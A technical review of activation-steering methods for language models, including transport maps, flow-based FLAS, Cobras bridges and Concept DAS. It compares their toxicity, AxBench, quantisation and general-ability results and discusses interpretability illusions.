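The toxicity columns compare each map with DiM at equal strength, and the perplexity columns compare them at matched toxicity. Negative numbers mean the map did better than DiM. The token-level map improves on DiM in both toxicity and perplexity, but only where steering is strong enough to raise perplexity substantially. On openings that weren't toxic to begin with, steering at strength 3 raised perplexity by 23–37% with every map, including DiM.

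Matching models by the size of the steering effect can mislead when strong steering breaks the output. Bhandari and Wade (2026), in *Steering Under Compression*, steered the length of models' reasoning and planned to compare models at the strength that produced a set fraction of the largest change in length. At extreme strengths, the models produced no usable text, which counted as a length of zero and often as the largest change. The matched strengths then fell where the output was breaking down. Excluding strengths at which more than 10% of outputs failed largely fixed the comparison.

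Toxicity scores have the same weakness, since broken text is rarely toxic. Makarov therefore measured repetition as the share of four-word sequences that are distinct. This share was about 0.9 for DiM and similar for the token-level map. When he changed only ε, raising it to the CHaRS default, the share fell to 0.53 on Gemma and 0.63 on Granite at strength 3, and the text broke down into fragments. On Gemma, perplexity improved slightly between strengths 2 and 3 while the text got worse, because loops of short words are easy to predict.

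The blurred plan in the two-cluster example suggests why. It sends both source clusters to the same point, (1.6, 3.6), so if each activation follows its own cluster's displacement, the clusters coincide at strength 1. At strength 3 they are at (4.8, 10.8) and (−3.2, 10.8), twice as far apart as they began and in the opposite order. A small multiplier produces the same collapse and reversal in Linear-AcT. With wide weights, as in the CHaRS defaults, both clusters move by nearly the DiM vector, so they don't collapse or reverse. Makarov offers a similar geometric explanation but didn't test it.

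### What causes the improvement

The nearly constant map in the table above is a reason not to conclude too quickly that different tokens need different shifts. It uses the same 32 clusters and the same plan, but its bandwidth is so wide that distance hardly matters, and its weights ignore cluster size. Every token therefore gets almost the same shift, the unweighted average of the 32 displacements. The proof covers only the average weighted by cluster size, so the unweighted average can differ from DiM. With the optimal transport plan in the two-cluster example, the unweighted average is (0.5, 4.5), while DiM is (0.8, 3.6).

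This single vector also left about 30% less toxicity than DiM on both models. This is partly because it is 4–10% longer in the DiM direction, but its output also had somewhat lower perplexity at matched toxicity, significantly so on Granite at strength 3. A plain average gives small clusters more weight than DiM does. The largest clusters mostly hold function words and other common words, and Makarov found that many of the longest displacements belong to smaller clusters of profanity and slurs. Perhaps DiM is a slightly poor choice of vector here because common words dominate its average.

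On Granite at strength 3, the token-level map reduced toxicity further than the nearly constant one, by 32% of the toxicity that remains under DiM. On Gemma, the two didn't differ significantly in toxicity, though the token-level map produced more fluent text at matched toxicity. The two maps differ in both bandwidth and their use of cluster sizes, so even the Granite result doesn't isolate the benefit of treating tokens differently. A better control would be a fixed vector equal to the token-level map's average shift, but Makarov didn't test one. He also didn't try simpler ways of pairing the clusters, so optimal transport may not be needed either.

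His measurements show that the token-level map moves words typical of toxic comments only 1–6% farther in the DiM direction than DiM does, and moves function words and punctuation 11–17% less far. It also gives each token its own sideways shift, about a third as long as the DiM vector. The benefit also varies by prompt. On Gemma at strength 2, toxicity was clearly lower than with DiM for 6% of the prompts and clearly higher for 4.5%. On Granite at the same strength, it was clearly lower for 10% and clearly higher for 7%.

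### Different classifiers disagree

Makarov's main toxicity classifier, toxic-bert, was trained on Jigsaw comments, and the maps were fitted to texts from the same collection. A map might therefore remove only the features this classifier relies on, so he also scored the same continuations with two other classifiers. One was trained on offensive tweets and the other on ToxiGen, a set of machine-written statements that includes implicit hate speech. The table compares the token-level map with DiM at equal strength.

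| Classifier | Gemma, λ = 2 | Gemma, λ = 3 | Granite, λ = 2 | Granite, λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| toxic-bert | −16% | −39% | −29% | −61% |
| Offensive tweets | −3% | −9% | −7% | −18% |
| ToxiGen | −12% | −21% | −28% | −56% |

All the differences favour the token-level map, and on Granite all are significant after correction for the number of tests. On Gemma, only the tweet classifier confirms the result, and only at strength 3. The gain may therefore come largely from removing swear words and slurs, which would fit the contents of the clusters with the longest displacements.

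The choice of classifier also affects the fluency comparison, because it determines which strength of DiM counts as producing equally toxic text. With a fourth judge, a commercial model called JEV, the reduction in perplexity at strength 3 was 4.8% on Gemma instead of 7.2%, and 6.4% on Granite instead of 12.5%. No people rated the texts.

### Steering quantised models

Many people run quantised language models, which store their weights with fewer bits to save memory. INT8 uses eight bits per weight and NF4 uses four. Quantisation changes the activations slightly, so a map fitted to the original model might not suit the quantised one.

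Quantisation seems to do little damage to steering with fixed vectors. Bhandari and Wade computed steering vectors separately for the original and quantised versions of four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The two sets of vectors had a cosine similarity of at least 0.989 for INT8 and 0.945 for NF4, where 1 means identical directions. On three of the models, they matched the steering effect on sentiment between versions and measured how much accuracy fell on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. With INT8, the loss was 1 percentage point smaller than in the original models, and the 90% interval (2.6 points smaller to 0.7 larger) lay within their equivalence margin of 3 points. The interval for NF4 (6.7 points smaller to 3.3 larger) was too wide to establish whether the losses were equivalent. Quantisation alone could do far more harm, as NF4 lowered Mistral-7B's accuracy from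 54.5% to 36.5% before any steering.

A clustered map has more parts that could go wrong, since its clusters, plan and weights all depend on the activations. But the averaging proof shows that as long as the weights stay near the cluster sizes, the average shift stays near DiM and changes only as much as DiM does. With a bandwidth of 1 and weights that include cluster size, Makarov found that refitting on the NF4 model changed the average shift by 11–13%, about the same as for DiM. Without cluster sizes in the weights, just restarting the clustering with another random seed changed it by 12–29%.

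The token-level map still outperformed DiM on the quantised models. The table shows the difference in toxicity between the two methods at strength 3, with both run on the same version of the model.

| Version of the model | Gemma | Granite |
|---|---|---|
| Original | −39% | −61% |
| INT8, map from the original model | −29% | −60% |
| NF4, map from the original model | −46% | −56% |
| NF4, map refitted on the NF4 model | −36% | −57% |

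Under NF4, reusing the token-level map from the original model did not leave significantly more toxicity than refitting it. The confidence intervals include increases of at most 14% of the toxicity that DiM leaves, so one can probably fit such a map once and reuse it. Without steering, NF4 made the Granite model 12% more toxic, while INT8 had no significant effect on either model.

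## Moving activations along learned paths: flows and bridges

In CHaRS, the shift depends on where an activation starts, but it happens in a single step. Other methods take several small steps and compute a new direction after each one. *Beyond Steering Vector* introduced one such method, FLAS (flow-based activation steering), in May 2026. FLAS computes its directions with a small neural network that takes a description of the desired concept as input. Cobras, also from 2026, computes them by comparing the activation with stored examples.

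### How FLAS steers

A velocity field assigns a direction and a speed to every point in activation space. In FLAS the velocity v also depends on the concept description c and on a time t, which runs from 0 to T while the activation moves:

dh/dt = v(h, t, c)

A computer follows this path approximately, in N short straight steps:

hₖ₊₁ = hₖ + (T/N) v(hₖ, kT/N, c)

FLAS normally takes three steps, and T sets the steering strength. If v were the same vector everywhere, the steps would add up to h + Tv, so adding a fixed vector is a special case of FLAS.

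A single transformer block computes v. It attends to the concept description, then to the activations of earlier tokens, and ends with a multilayer perceptron, so each token can move in its own direction. The block has 97.6 million parameters for Gemma-2-2B-IT and 255 million for the 9-billion-parameter model. The block is much larger than a steering vector, which has 2,304 numbers, but the same block works for every concept. Separate fixed vectors for all 16,000 training concepts would take about 37 million numbers.

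FLAS uses no target activations in training. Each example consists of an instruction, a concept and an answer that expresses the concept. The frozen model processes the answer with steering at layer 20, and training adjusts the block to make the answer's tokens more likely:

loss = −Σ log p(yᵢ | instruction, earlier tokens, steering towards c)

T varies at random between 0.5 and 2 during training so the block works at a range of strengths. A small penalty applies when the last steps for different concepts point in similar directions.

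Because the block runs three times for every token, it slows generation by 52% on the smaller model and 39% on the larger one. Adding a fixed vector takes almost no extra time.

### Scoring on AxBench

In *AxBench* (2025), Wu, Arora and colleagues built a benchmark for steering towards hundreds of narrow concepts, such as "phrases indicating time indicators or duration". The steered model answers everyday instructions, and GPT-4o-mini rates each answer 0, 1 or 2 for the presence of the concept (C), for following the instruction (I) and for fluency (F). The score is the harmonic mean of the three:

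score = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give a score of 1.5. If any rating is 0, the score is 0, so a method can't make up for broken text by expressing the concept strongly.

For each of 500 concepts, Wu and colleagues had 72 training answers with the concept and 72 without. They tried 14 steering strengths, used five instructions to choose the best one for each concept, and tested it on five others. With steering at layer 20, DiM scored 0.178 on the 2-billion-parameter model and 0.322 on the 9-billion one. Prompting, in which GPT-4o-mini writes a steering prompt for each concept, scored 0.731 and 1.075. In *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026), these prompts averaged 93 tokens and scored a similar 1.079 on the larger model.

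DiM was among the best methods for detecting concepts in text, despite its low steering score. The training data may partly explain the low score, since GPT-4o-mini wrote the answers with the concept and Gemma wrote those without it. The vector therefore also contains the difference between GPT-4o-mini's style and Gemma's. Transport maps fitted to the same data have this problem too. *Beyond Steering Vector* tested Linear-AcT at layer 20, where the method scored 0.144 and 0.270, slightly below DiM on both steered models.

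### FLAS against prompting

The table gives scores on concepts from the training set and on new ones. HyperSteer is a network that takes the concept description and outputs a single vector to add to the activations.

| Method | 2B: trained concepts | 2B: new concepts | 9B: trained concepts | 9B: new concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiM | 0.178 | – | 0.322 | – |
| Linear-AcT, every layer | 0.187 | – | 0.161 | – |
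| Prompting | 0.731 | 0.762 | 1.075 | 1.091 |
| HyperSteer | 0.742 | 0.608 | 1.091 | 0.934 |
| FLAS | 1.025 | 1.015 | 1.185 | 1.113 |

FLAS clearly beats prompting on the smaller model, even for concepts it wasn't trained on. On the larger model, the two are about level on new concepts, with FLAS ahead by only 0.022. The original list of new concepts isn't public, so the FLAS experiments used 100 drawn at random, and on the smaller model the choice of concepts alone can change the score by about 0.04.

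FLAS looks easier to control than earlier methods. All its scores use T = 2, whereas DiM's strength was tuned for each concept. On the smaller model, raising T to 4, twice the largest value in training, increased the concept rating to 1.33 and left fluency at 0.85 out of 2. On the larger model, DiM, Linear-AcT and a trained vector collapsed at high strengths.

However, AxBench doesn't measure whether an answer is true. When FLAS steered a model toward the concept "numerical references or identifiers" and the model was asked why stars are hard to see in cities, it wrote that "181,000 artificial lights illuminate the sky at night" and that rural areas might have 75 stars. GPT-4o-mini gave this answer full marks for following the instruction. The FLAS experiments didn't separately test knowledge or reasoning, so any side effects on them are unknown.

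### Curved paths and separate directions for each token

Taking several steps helps. On new concepts, the smaller model scored 0.837 with one step, 0.970 with two and 1.015 with three. Ten steps gave 1.020, which isn't a significant improvement over three. Even with one step, FLAS beat prompting, and the shift depended on the activation and its context.

The paths are curved. In a ten-step version, the late steps pointed in similar directions (cosine similarity above 0.7), but the early steps had a similarity below 0.25 to them. Paths for different concepts started in a shared direction, then bent towards separate regions. *Beyond Steering Vector* takes this as evidence that effective steering requires curved paths, and suggests that earlier assumptions about the geometry of activation space may be incomplete.

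I would be wary of that inference.

The loss depends only on the activation's endpoint, which a single straight step could also reach. Extra steps let the block compute a more complicated endpoint, much as extra layers would. The path may also bend partly because the penalty pushes the last steps for different concepts apart but doesn't apply to the early steps.

The differences between tokens are more informative, because they concern where the activations end up. The total shifts of two tokens in the same text had an average cosine similarity of only 0.29, whereas a fixed vector would give 1. *Steer Like the LLM* (Heyman and Vandeputte, 2026) found something similar in ordinary prompting, where a prompt that asks for a trait strongly changes the activations of some tokens and barely affects others.

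### How much comes from training

FLAS differs from DiM in its training objective and data as well as in the shape of its map. Heyman and Vandeputte's results help to separate these differences because they include several fixed vectors at layer 20 that differ only in how they were obtained.

| Fixed vector | 2B | 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.178 | 0.322 |
| Trained to make the desired answers likely | 0.504 | 0.633 |
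| Trained on pairs of answers with and without the concept | 0.606 | 0.892 |
| Trained to imitate the activations under a steering prompt | 0.311 | 0.903 |

For the last row, they ran the model on each answer with and without a steering prompt, and trained the vector to make the unprompted activations resemble the prompted ones. On the larger model, this vector scored nearly three times as high as DiM, though the map is no more flexible. For concepts in the training set, the best fixed vector closes about half of the gap between DiM and FLAS on the smaller model and two thirds on the larger one.

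Training a separate vector for every layer raised the scores to 0.783 and 1.053, close to or above those of prompting. Letting the strength vary by token raised them further, to 0.871 and 1.120. So most of DiM's deficit on AxBench comes from the choice of vector, and a smaller part comes from keeping the vector fixed.

The amount of data matters too. FLAS needed between 1,900 and 5,500 training concepts to overtake prompting on new ones, and its score was still rising at 16,000. Size alone doesn't explain its success. HyperSteer has 2.6 billion parameters on the smaller model, about 27 times as many as FLAS, but scored 0.608 on new concepts, against 0.837 for FLAS with a single step. This suggests that adapting the shift to each token helps, although the two networks differ in other ways.

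The judge, GPT-4o-mini, may also favour trained methods because it wrote the answers that FLAS learned from. A prompted Gemma instead works the concept into its answers in its own way.

### Cobras and the Schrödinger bridge

*Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (Cobras; Dalili, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) starts from two given sets of activations, as AcT and CHaRS do. At any one layer, activations have nearly the same length, with a standard deviation of 2.5–7.3% of the mean in the four models tested. Cobras therefore treats them as points on a sphere, changes only their direction, and restores the original length afterwards.

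Imagine points wandering over this sphere at random. A Schrödinger bridge is the random process that stays closest to such wandering while starting from the source distribution and ending at the target distribution:

minimise KL(P ‖ Q), where P starts at the source and ends at the target

Q is the random wandering, and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much P differs from it. For finite samples, solving this only requires deciding how much mass goes from each source activation to each target activation. Like CHaRS, Cobras computes this kind of entropic plan with Sinkhorn's algorithm, but it pairs single activations instead of clusters and measures distance by angle.

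The steering direction at a point x is then

v(x) = Σ wᵢ⁺(x) log_x(hᵢ⁺) − Σ wⱼ⁻(x) log_x(hⱼ⁻)

where log_x(h) is an arrow along the surface from x towards the stored activation h, as long as the angle between them. The sums run over target and source activations respectively, so v pulls x towards the target and pushes it away from the source. The weights combine the plan with how close each stored activation is to x. Cobras takes ten steps of equal length and recomputes v after each.

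The length of the steps depends on DiM. Cobras multiplies it by

s(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(40 cos(x, μ)))

where μ is the DiM direction. An activation perpendicular to μ gets half of the full strength. At a cosine of 0.1 the factor is only 0.02, so activations that already point slightly towards the target hardly move.

### Results on helpfulness, truthfulness and toxicity

Dalili and colleagues compared Cobras with several earlier methods on helpfulness, truthfulness and toxicity. Helpfulness is the share of answers that a reward model scores higher than the unsteered model's, so 50% means no change. Truthfulness is the share of TruthfulQA answers that are both true and informative, and toxicity is the average Perspective API score.

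| Steering | Mistral-7B: helpful | Truthful | Toxicity | Llama3.1-8B: helpful | Truthful | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.0% | 36.9% | 0.207 | 50.0% | 43.0% | 0.218 |
| CAA | 53.7% | 63.2% | 0.167 | 50.9% | 61.0% | 0.152 |
| MiMiC | 48.5% | 41.6% | 0.192 | 54.9% | 52.8% | 0.198 |
| Linear-AcT | 53.0% | 42.7% | 0.189 | 52.5% | 51.0% | 0.199 |
| Cobras | 57.1% | 66.4% | 0.096 | 59.7% | 68.1% | 0.107 |

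Cobras did best on all three tasks for both models. Its gains were smaller on Qwen2.5-7B and Falcon-7B. On Falcon-7B, CAA left less toxicity than Cobras (0.076 against 0.138), but its perplexity was much higher (75.6 against 15.3).

CAA also beat both affine transport maps on truthfulness and toxicity for the two models in the table. However, Dalili and colleagues tuned CAA's strength for each model and task, while they used published settings for methods without a comparable strength parameter, apparently including MiMiC and Linear-AcT. CAA's advantage may therefore come from stronger steering rather than from a weakness in matching covariances or spreads.

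The bridge itself seems to contribute little to Cobras's lead. When Dalili and colleagues gave all stored activations equal weight, truthfulness on Llama (with the support gate described below) fell only from 63.6% to 62.9%, which is within the variation between runs. If the weights are equal and the angles to the stored activations are similar, v is roughly the DiM vector flattened onto the surface of the sphere. Taking ten steps instead of one improved truthfulness by 3.9 points on Llama but only 0.4 on Mistral.

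The rule for step length mattered far more. Without the factor s, truthfulness fell to 34.3%, mainly because the answers became uninformative. When Dalili and colleagues instead shortened all the steps to match the average length with s, truthfulness was still only 50.4%. So it helps to steer some activations less than others, and DiM alone is enough to identify which ones.

### Leaving unfamiliar prompts alone

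AcT limits each coordinate's map to the range of values in the source sample. Cobras has a similar safeguard for whole prompts, the support gate. It scores how far the last token of the prompt lies from the stored activations, using the fitted bridge to weight them, and compares the score with those of reference prompts from the training task. If r is the share of reference prompts that lie closer, the gate multiplies the strength by

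g = min(1, (1 − r)/(1 − p))

With p = 0.7, steering is at full strength up to the 70th percentile, at half strength at the 85th, and off for prompts farther away than every reference prompt. Cobras keeps the same g for the whole answer.

The table shows the results of steering Llama3.1-8B for truthfulness. The nearest-neighbour gate is a simpler version that uses only the distance to the source activations and needs no bridge.

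| Steering | Truthful | MMLU | GSM8K (mathematics) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 61.6% | 48.7% |
| CAA | 61.0% | 59.8% | 15.8% |
| CAA, nearest-neighbour gate | 58.6% | 61.6% | 48.9% |
| Cobras, no gate | 68.1% | 48.5% | 1.3% |
| Cobras, support gate (p = 0.8) | 64.8% | 61.6% | 48.6% |
| Cobras, nearest-neighbour gate | 63.6% | 61.6% | 47.7% |

Without a gate, Cobras left the model almost unable to do mathematics, and it did more damage than CAA. Either gate prevented this but lowered truthfulness by three to five points, and the simple gate worked just as well for CAA. The protection therefore comes from deciding when to steer, which can also be done with a fixed vector. The nearest-neighbour gate is harder to tune, though. Raising its distance threshold from the 98th to the 99.5th percentile cut Cobras's GSM8K accuracy from 47.5% to 11.6%.

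These tests are rather easy for a gate because the GSM8K and MMLU prompts contain solved examples and so look quite unlike TruthfulQA prompts. With p = 0.7, the support gate let through 7% of the steering on GSM8K and none on MMLU, so the model was hardly being steered and kept its accuracy. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions given with the same instruction as TruthfulQA, half of the steering remained. Accuracy there fell from 67.1% to 65.6%, and to 60.3% with p = 0.9.

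Cobras slows generation by 32%. Using a quarter of the stored activations and two steps reduces the slowdown to 7% but lowers truthfulness by 1.8 points.

### Whether this is still transport

In MiMiC and AcT, transport means mapping the source distribution of activations onto a given target distribution, preferably with little movement. FLAS does neither, because its loss includes no target activations and no penalty on distance. Training instead makes the desired answers more likely, which is the same as reducing the divergence between their distribution and that of the steered model's output. Concept DAS also matches output distributions. Many different distributions of activations could produce the same text, so success on AxBench is little evidence of whether FLAS's activations resemble natural ones.

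Cobras starts from two given distributions, and the exact bridge would carry one onto the other. But the steering rule takes only a direction from the bridge and sets the distance separately, so the steered activations needn't match the target. Dalili and colleagues prove that as the plan becomes completely blurred, v approaches the direction in which the log ratio of target density to source density rises fastest.

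Following that direction also fails to transport the source distribution onto the target. In the earlier one-dimensional example, the source has mean 0 and standard deviation 2, and the target has mean 3 and standard deviation 1. The log ratio then has slope 3 − 0.75x, which is zero at x = 4, so every activation moves towards 4 and the distribution shrinks to a point. When its standard deviation reaches the target's value of 1, its mean is only 2 rather than 3, so it never matches the target.

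Flow matching comes closer to real transport. *UniSteer* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a network on mixtures of random noise and real activations, (1 − t) × noise + t × activation, to predict the velocity, activation − noise. With enough data, following the predicted velocities turns noise into activations typical of a given description. To steer, UniSteer moves an activation part of the way back towards noise under a description of its current property, then forward again under a description of the wanted one. If the network were perfect and the activation went all the way back, this would carry the source distribution exactly onto the target, though not by the shortest route.

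On ten AxBench concepts, UniSteer scored 0.68 on Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 0.11 for CAA and 0.60 for LoReFT, a trained low-rank edit. On Llama-3.2-1B, LoReFT scored higher, with 0.42 to UniSteer's 0.36. UniSteer learned from about 270,000 examples, so here too the more flexible map also had more training. Shi and colleagues didn't test mathematics or complex reasoning.

*Steering Large Reasoning Models towards Concise Reasoning via Flow Matching* (2026) also trains a flow, but directly from source to target activations, to shorten a model's reasoning. It describes two obstacles: a few activation values are orders of magnitude larger than the rest and can make the path diverge, and the learned velocity is close to zero in some regions between source and target. Training the same network once by flow matching and once on desired outputs would show what matching the activations adds, but the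 FLAS and UniSteer experiments don't include that comparison.

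## Matching the distribution of outputs: Concept DAS

A map can change the activations at one layer exactly as intended and still leave the text almost unchanged. In the MidSteer experiments, removing all linear information about horses from Llama-2's attention outputs barely reduced how much the model wrote about horses. An alternative is to train the steering on the model's outputs, so that the next-token probabilities come close to those the model gives when a prompt asks for the concept. *Faithful Bi-Directional Model Steering via Distribution Matching and Distributed Interchange Interventions* (Bao, Zhang et al., ICLR 2026) does this with a method called Concept DAS (CDAS).

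### Swapping one component of an activation

CDAS steers with an interchange intervention, which replaces part of an activation with the same part of an activation from another input. The part is the component along a single direction w, a vector of length 1:

h → h + (a − wᵀh)w

Here wᵀh is the current component of the activation h along w, and a is the component taken from the other input. The part of h perpendicular to w stays the same.

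Suppose the component is 1 for an ordinary prompt and 5 for a prompt that asks for flowers. Swapping the flower value into the ordinary prompt's activation adds 4w. The reverse swap subtracts 4w, so the same direction can add or remove the concept. Swapping the flower value into an activation with a component of 4 adds only w, and swapping it into one with a component of 6 subtracts w. DiM would move all three activations by the same amount.

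The value a also sets the steering strength. During training, a always comes from a real activation, so w is trained only at strengths that the model produces by itself. Bao and colleagues argue that this keeps steered activations closer to natural ones and leaves less to tune by hand.

If a is constant, the swap is an affine map that gives every activation the same component along w, which flattens the cloud of activations in that direction. If a varies as it does across target texts, the component matches the target's mean, spread and tails, but its correlations with other directions can still be wrong. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, illustrate this with activations that fill a disc. If the disc has radius 1, the points (1, 0) and (0, 1) lie on its edge, but combining the first coordinate of (1, 0)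 with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc. They also found that both swaps and mean shifts moved activations in real networks away from their natural distribution.

### Comparing whole distributions of next tokens

The swap comes from distributed alignment search (DAS), which *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced to locate variables inside a network. DAS takes pairs of inputs, swaps the component along a direction between them, and adjusts that direction by gradient descent until the model gives the answer it should give after the swap. This requires a known right answer, and Bao notes in a poster on CDAS that open-ended writing rarely has one.

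CDAS instead compares all the next-token probabilities, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence. For two distributions p and q, let m be their average, mᵢ = (pᵢ + qᵢ)/2. Then

JS(p, q) = ½ Σ pᵢ log₂(pᵢ/mᵢ) + ½ Σ qᵢ log₂(qᵢ/mᵢ)

With logarithms to base 2, the divergence is 0 when the distributions are equal and 1 when they have no token in common. The Kullback–Leibler divergence can be infinite if a token has zero probability in one distribution but not in the other.

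Suppose the text so far is "She picked a" and only three tokens can follow. The target column lists the model's probabilities when we prompt it to write about flowers.

| Next token | Target | Unsteered | Always "rose" |
|---|---|---|---|
| rose | 0.6 | 0.2 | 1 |
| tulip | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| book | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Divergence from target | 0 | 0.18 | 0.24 |

For the unsteered model, m is (0.4, 0.3, 0.3). The two sums are 0.192 and 0.168, and their average is 0.18. A model that always writes "rose" is farther from the target than the unsteered model, but it gets a perfect likelihood score on this token if the training example continues with "rose".

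Each training example for CDAS has an ordinary prompt x with an answer y, and a prompt xᶜ that calls for the concept with an answer yᶜ. The loss has two parts:

1. Run the model on x followed by yᶜ, with the component from xᶜ swapped in. At each position in the answer, compare the next-token distribution with the one that the unedited model gives after xᶜ.
2. Run the model on xᶜ followed by y, with the component from x swapped in, and compare with the unedited model after x.

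Training averages the divergence over the positions in each answer, adds the two averages and adjusts w to lower the total. The second part trains the removal of the concept directly, so users don't have to rely on subtracting a vector that was trained to add it. The answers supply only the preceding words, and the targets are the model's own probabilities even if another model wrote the answers.

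### Scores on AxBench

Bao and colleagues tested CDAS on AxBench, which gives each answer a combined score from 0 to 2 for concept, instruction-following and fluency. They mainly compared it with RePS (reference-free preference steering), from *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2025). RePS trains an added vector to make an answer with the concept more likely than an answer without it. The likelihood column shows results for vectors trained only to make the desired answers likely.

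| Gemma-2 model and layer | Prompting | CDAS, tuned factor | CDAS, factor of 1 | RePS | Likelihood | DiM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B, layer 10 | 0.698 | 0.631 | 0.121 | 0.756 | 0.663 | 0.297 |
| 2B, layer 20 | 0.731 | 0.608 | 0.127 | 0.606 | 0.568 | 0.178 |
| 9B, layer 20 | 1.075 | 0.992 | 0.238 | 0.892 | 0.788 | 0.322 |
| 9B, layer 31 | 1.072 | 0.518 | 0.120 | 0.624 | 0.580 | 0.158 |

With a tuned factor, CDAS scored two to three times as high as DiM in all four settings. It clearly beat RePS at layer 20 of the larger model and tied with it at layer 20 of the smaller one. In the other two settings, RePS scored more than 0.1 higher than CDAS, and even plain likelihood training did better than CDAS. Prompting beat CDAS in all four settings, and FLAS, the learned flow, beat it at layer 20 of both models.

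With a factor of 1, CDAS scores lower than DiM, so its good results still depended on tuning the strength. This weakens the claim that CDAS takes its strength from data. An added vector can also learn its strength from data. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice*, by the same first author, trains the strength together with the direction, which removes the need to search for a strength for each concept. For likelihood-trained vectors, this raised the score from 0.663 to 0.736 at layer 10 of the smaller model and from 0.788 to 0.821 at layer 20 of the larger one. For preference-trained vectors, it made little difference (0.756 to 0.769, and 0.892 to 0.886).

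Bao and colleagues conclude that CDAS benefits a good deal from larger models. Comparing the two models at layer 20 is misleading because that layer is three quarters of the way through the smaller model (26 layers) but only about halfway through the larger one (42 layers). At comparable depths, CDAS's score rose from 0.631 on the smaller model to 0.992 on the larger one in the middle layers, but fell from 0.608 to 0.518 in the late layers. In the middle layers, CDAS reached 90% of the prompting score on the smaller model and 92% on the larger, while RePS fell from 108% to 83%. So CDAS seems to keep pace with prompting as models grow, at least at a well-chosen layer, which makes sense because its target is the prompted model.

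The figures for general abilities come from separate experiments on safety-related behaviours. The KL columns give a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which Bao and colleagues use to measure how far steering moves the model from its natural output distribution.

| Model | MMLU change, points: CDAS | RePS | DiM | KL: CDAS | RePS | DiM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | −0.01 | −2.46 | 0.02 | 4.67 | 13.79 | 11.25 |
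| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.20 | −35.57 | −0.09 | 4.26 | 7.47 | 5.77 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.05 | −20.24 | 0.00 | 3.72 | 12.91 | 7.25 |

CDAS preserved the models' knowledge, while RePS badly damaged it in the two larger models. DiM, which adds a fixed vector, preserved it too, so adding a fixed vector isn't the cause of the damage. On TruthfulQA, CDAS lowered the largest model's score by 2.6 points, while DiM raised it slightly. CDAS's advantage over DiM is its lower divergence, which it achieved while changing the steered behaviour more. These results don't show how much steering towards an AxBench concept harms a model's other abilities.

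### Whether the swap uses the model's own mechanism

Besides citing scores, Bao and colleagues argue for CDAS on the grounds that effective steering has to find the features the model itself uses for a concept. They say that training for a desired output instead imposes outside preferences on the model, which leads to overfitting and unnatural text.

In the RePS paper, Wu, Yu and colleagues take nearly the opposite view. The unsteered model is very unlikely to mention the Golden Gate Bridge when answering a programming question, so they see no reason to keep the steered model close to it. RePS even gives extra weight to answers that are unlikely under the unsteered model. BiPO, an earlier preference method that keeps the steered model close to the original, scored at most 0.217 in the four AxBench settings, which supports their point. CDAS avoids this problem because it stays close to the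 prompted model, for which mentioning the bridge is normal.

The contrast between likelihood and matching is also smaller than the "rose" example suggests. Given many answers sampled from the prompted model, likelihood training would favour the target distribution too, since a model that always writes "rose" gets an infinite loss on any answer containing "tulip". But a few dozen answers give only a sparse sample of the distribution, and AxBench's answers come from GPT-4o-mini. CDAS gets the full distribution at every position from the model it is steering.

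CDAS's success may therefore come from better training targets rather than from the swap. Heyman and Vandeputte trained a steering method to imitate prompting, and it also outperforms earlier methods without using a swap, though it also adapts its strength to each token. A comparison between CDAS and an added vector trained on the same loss is missing.

In the poster, Bao also interprets CDAS as context distillation, training a model to behave without a prompt as it would with one. But the steered activations needn't resemble prompted ones. A swap with a constant a gives every token the same component along w, whereas Heyman and Vandeputte found that prompting affects tokens very unevenly.

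### What the pairs can and can't establish

A match with the prompted model is evidence about a concept only if the two prompts differ only in that concept. If asking for flowers also makes the answers longer or more sentimental, a direction gets a lower loss by reproducing those changes too.

Experiments with simpler vectors show how much this can matter. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) computed mean-shift vectors for ten AxBench concepts, once from balanced examples and once from a set in which about 90% came from one group of topics. With the skewed set, the AxBench score fell from 0.565 to 0.306, and the vector had a cosine similarity of 0.849 with the topic direction. Removing that direction raised the score to 0.583. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) describes a similar problem in classification.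 If almost all of a model's mistakes are "entailment" answers, a vector from wrong to right answers mostly captures a preference for the other label. The original DAS experiments had a milder version of the problem, in which a direction that seemed to encode a relation between words could be broken down into the identities of the words.

AxBench's examples are rather artificial. Wu and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini for an answer related to the concept "even if the overall meaning is not fully coherent". CDAS still learns from what the model would write after such answers, though it doesn't have to imitate their wording.

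Even with clean pairs, matching outputs can't identify a unique direction. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that, to a linear approximation, the output stays the same if one adds to a steering vector any component that has no effect on later layers. A swap can also work through a pathway that the model never uses. Suppose an activation has two coordinates. The first is 1 with the concept and −1 without it, but it has no effect on later layers. The second is always 0, but a positive value would make the model write about the concept. The model normally expresses the concept through some other pathway. If w lies along the diagonal, swapping the concept's component into (−1, 0) gives (0, 1). The text changes as intended, although neither coordinate normally influences it.

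*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) calls this an interpretability illusion. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that good explanations can also meet the definition, and that the illusions found in practice came from how the experiments trained and evaluated the swaps.

Liu and Chen (2026) tested this danger directly in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*. They planted hidden pathways in four models with up to 7 billion parameters. The pathways have no effect on the ordinary test prompts, and switching them off reveals which swaps depend on them. When DAS was trained to swap "he" and "she" in models whose planted pathways drove neurons outside their usual range, 81–100% of the successful swaps worked mainly through those pathways. On subject–verb agreement, the share ranged from under 1% in GPT-2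 to 76% in Qwen2.5-7B. Gradient descent evidently finds whichever solution is easiest to learn, so a successful swap doesn't necessarily use the model's own mechanism.

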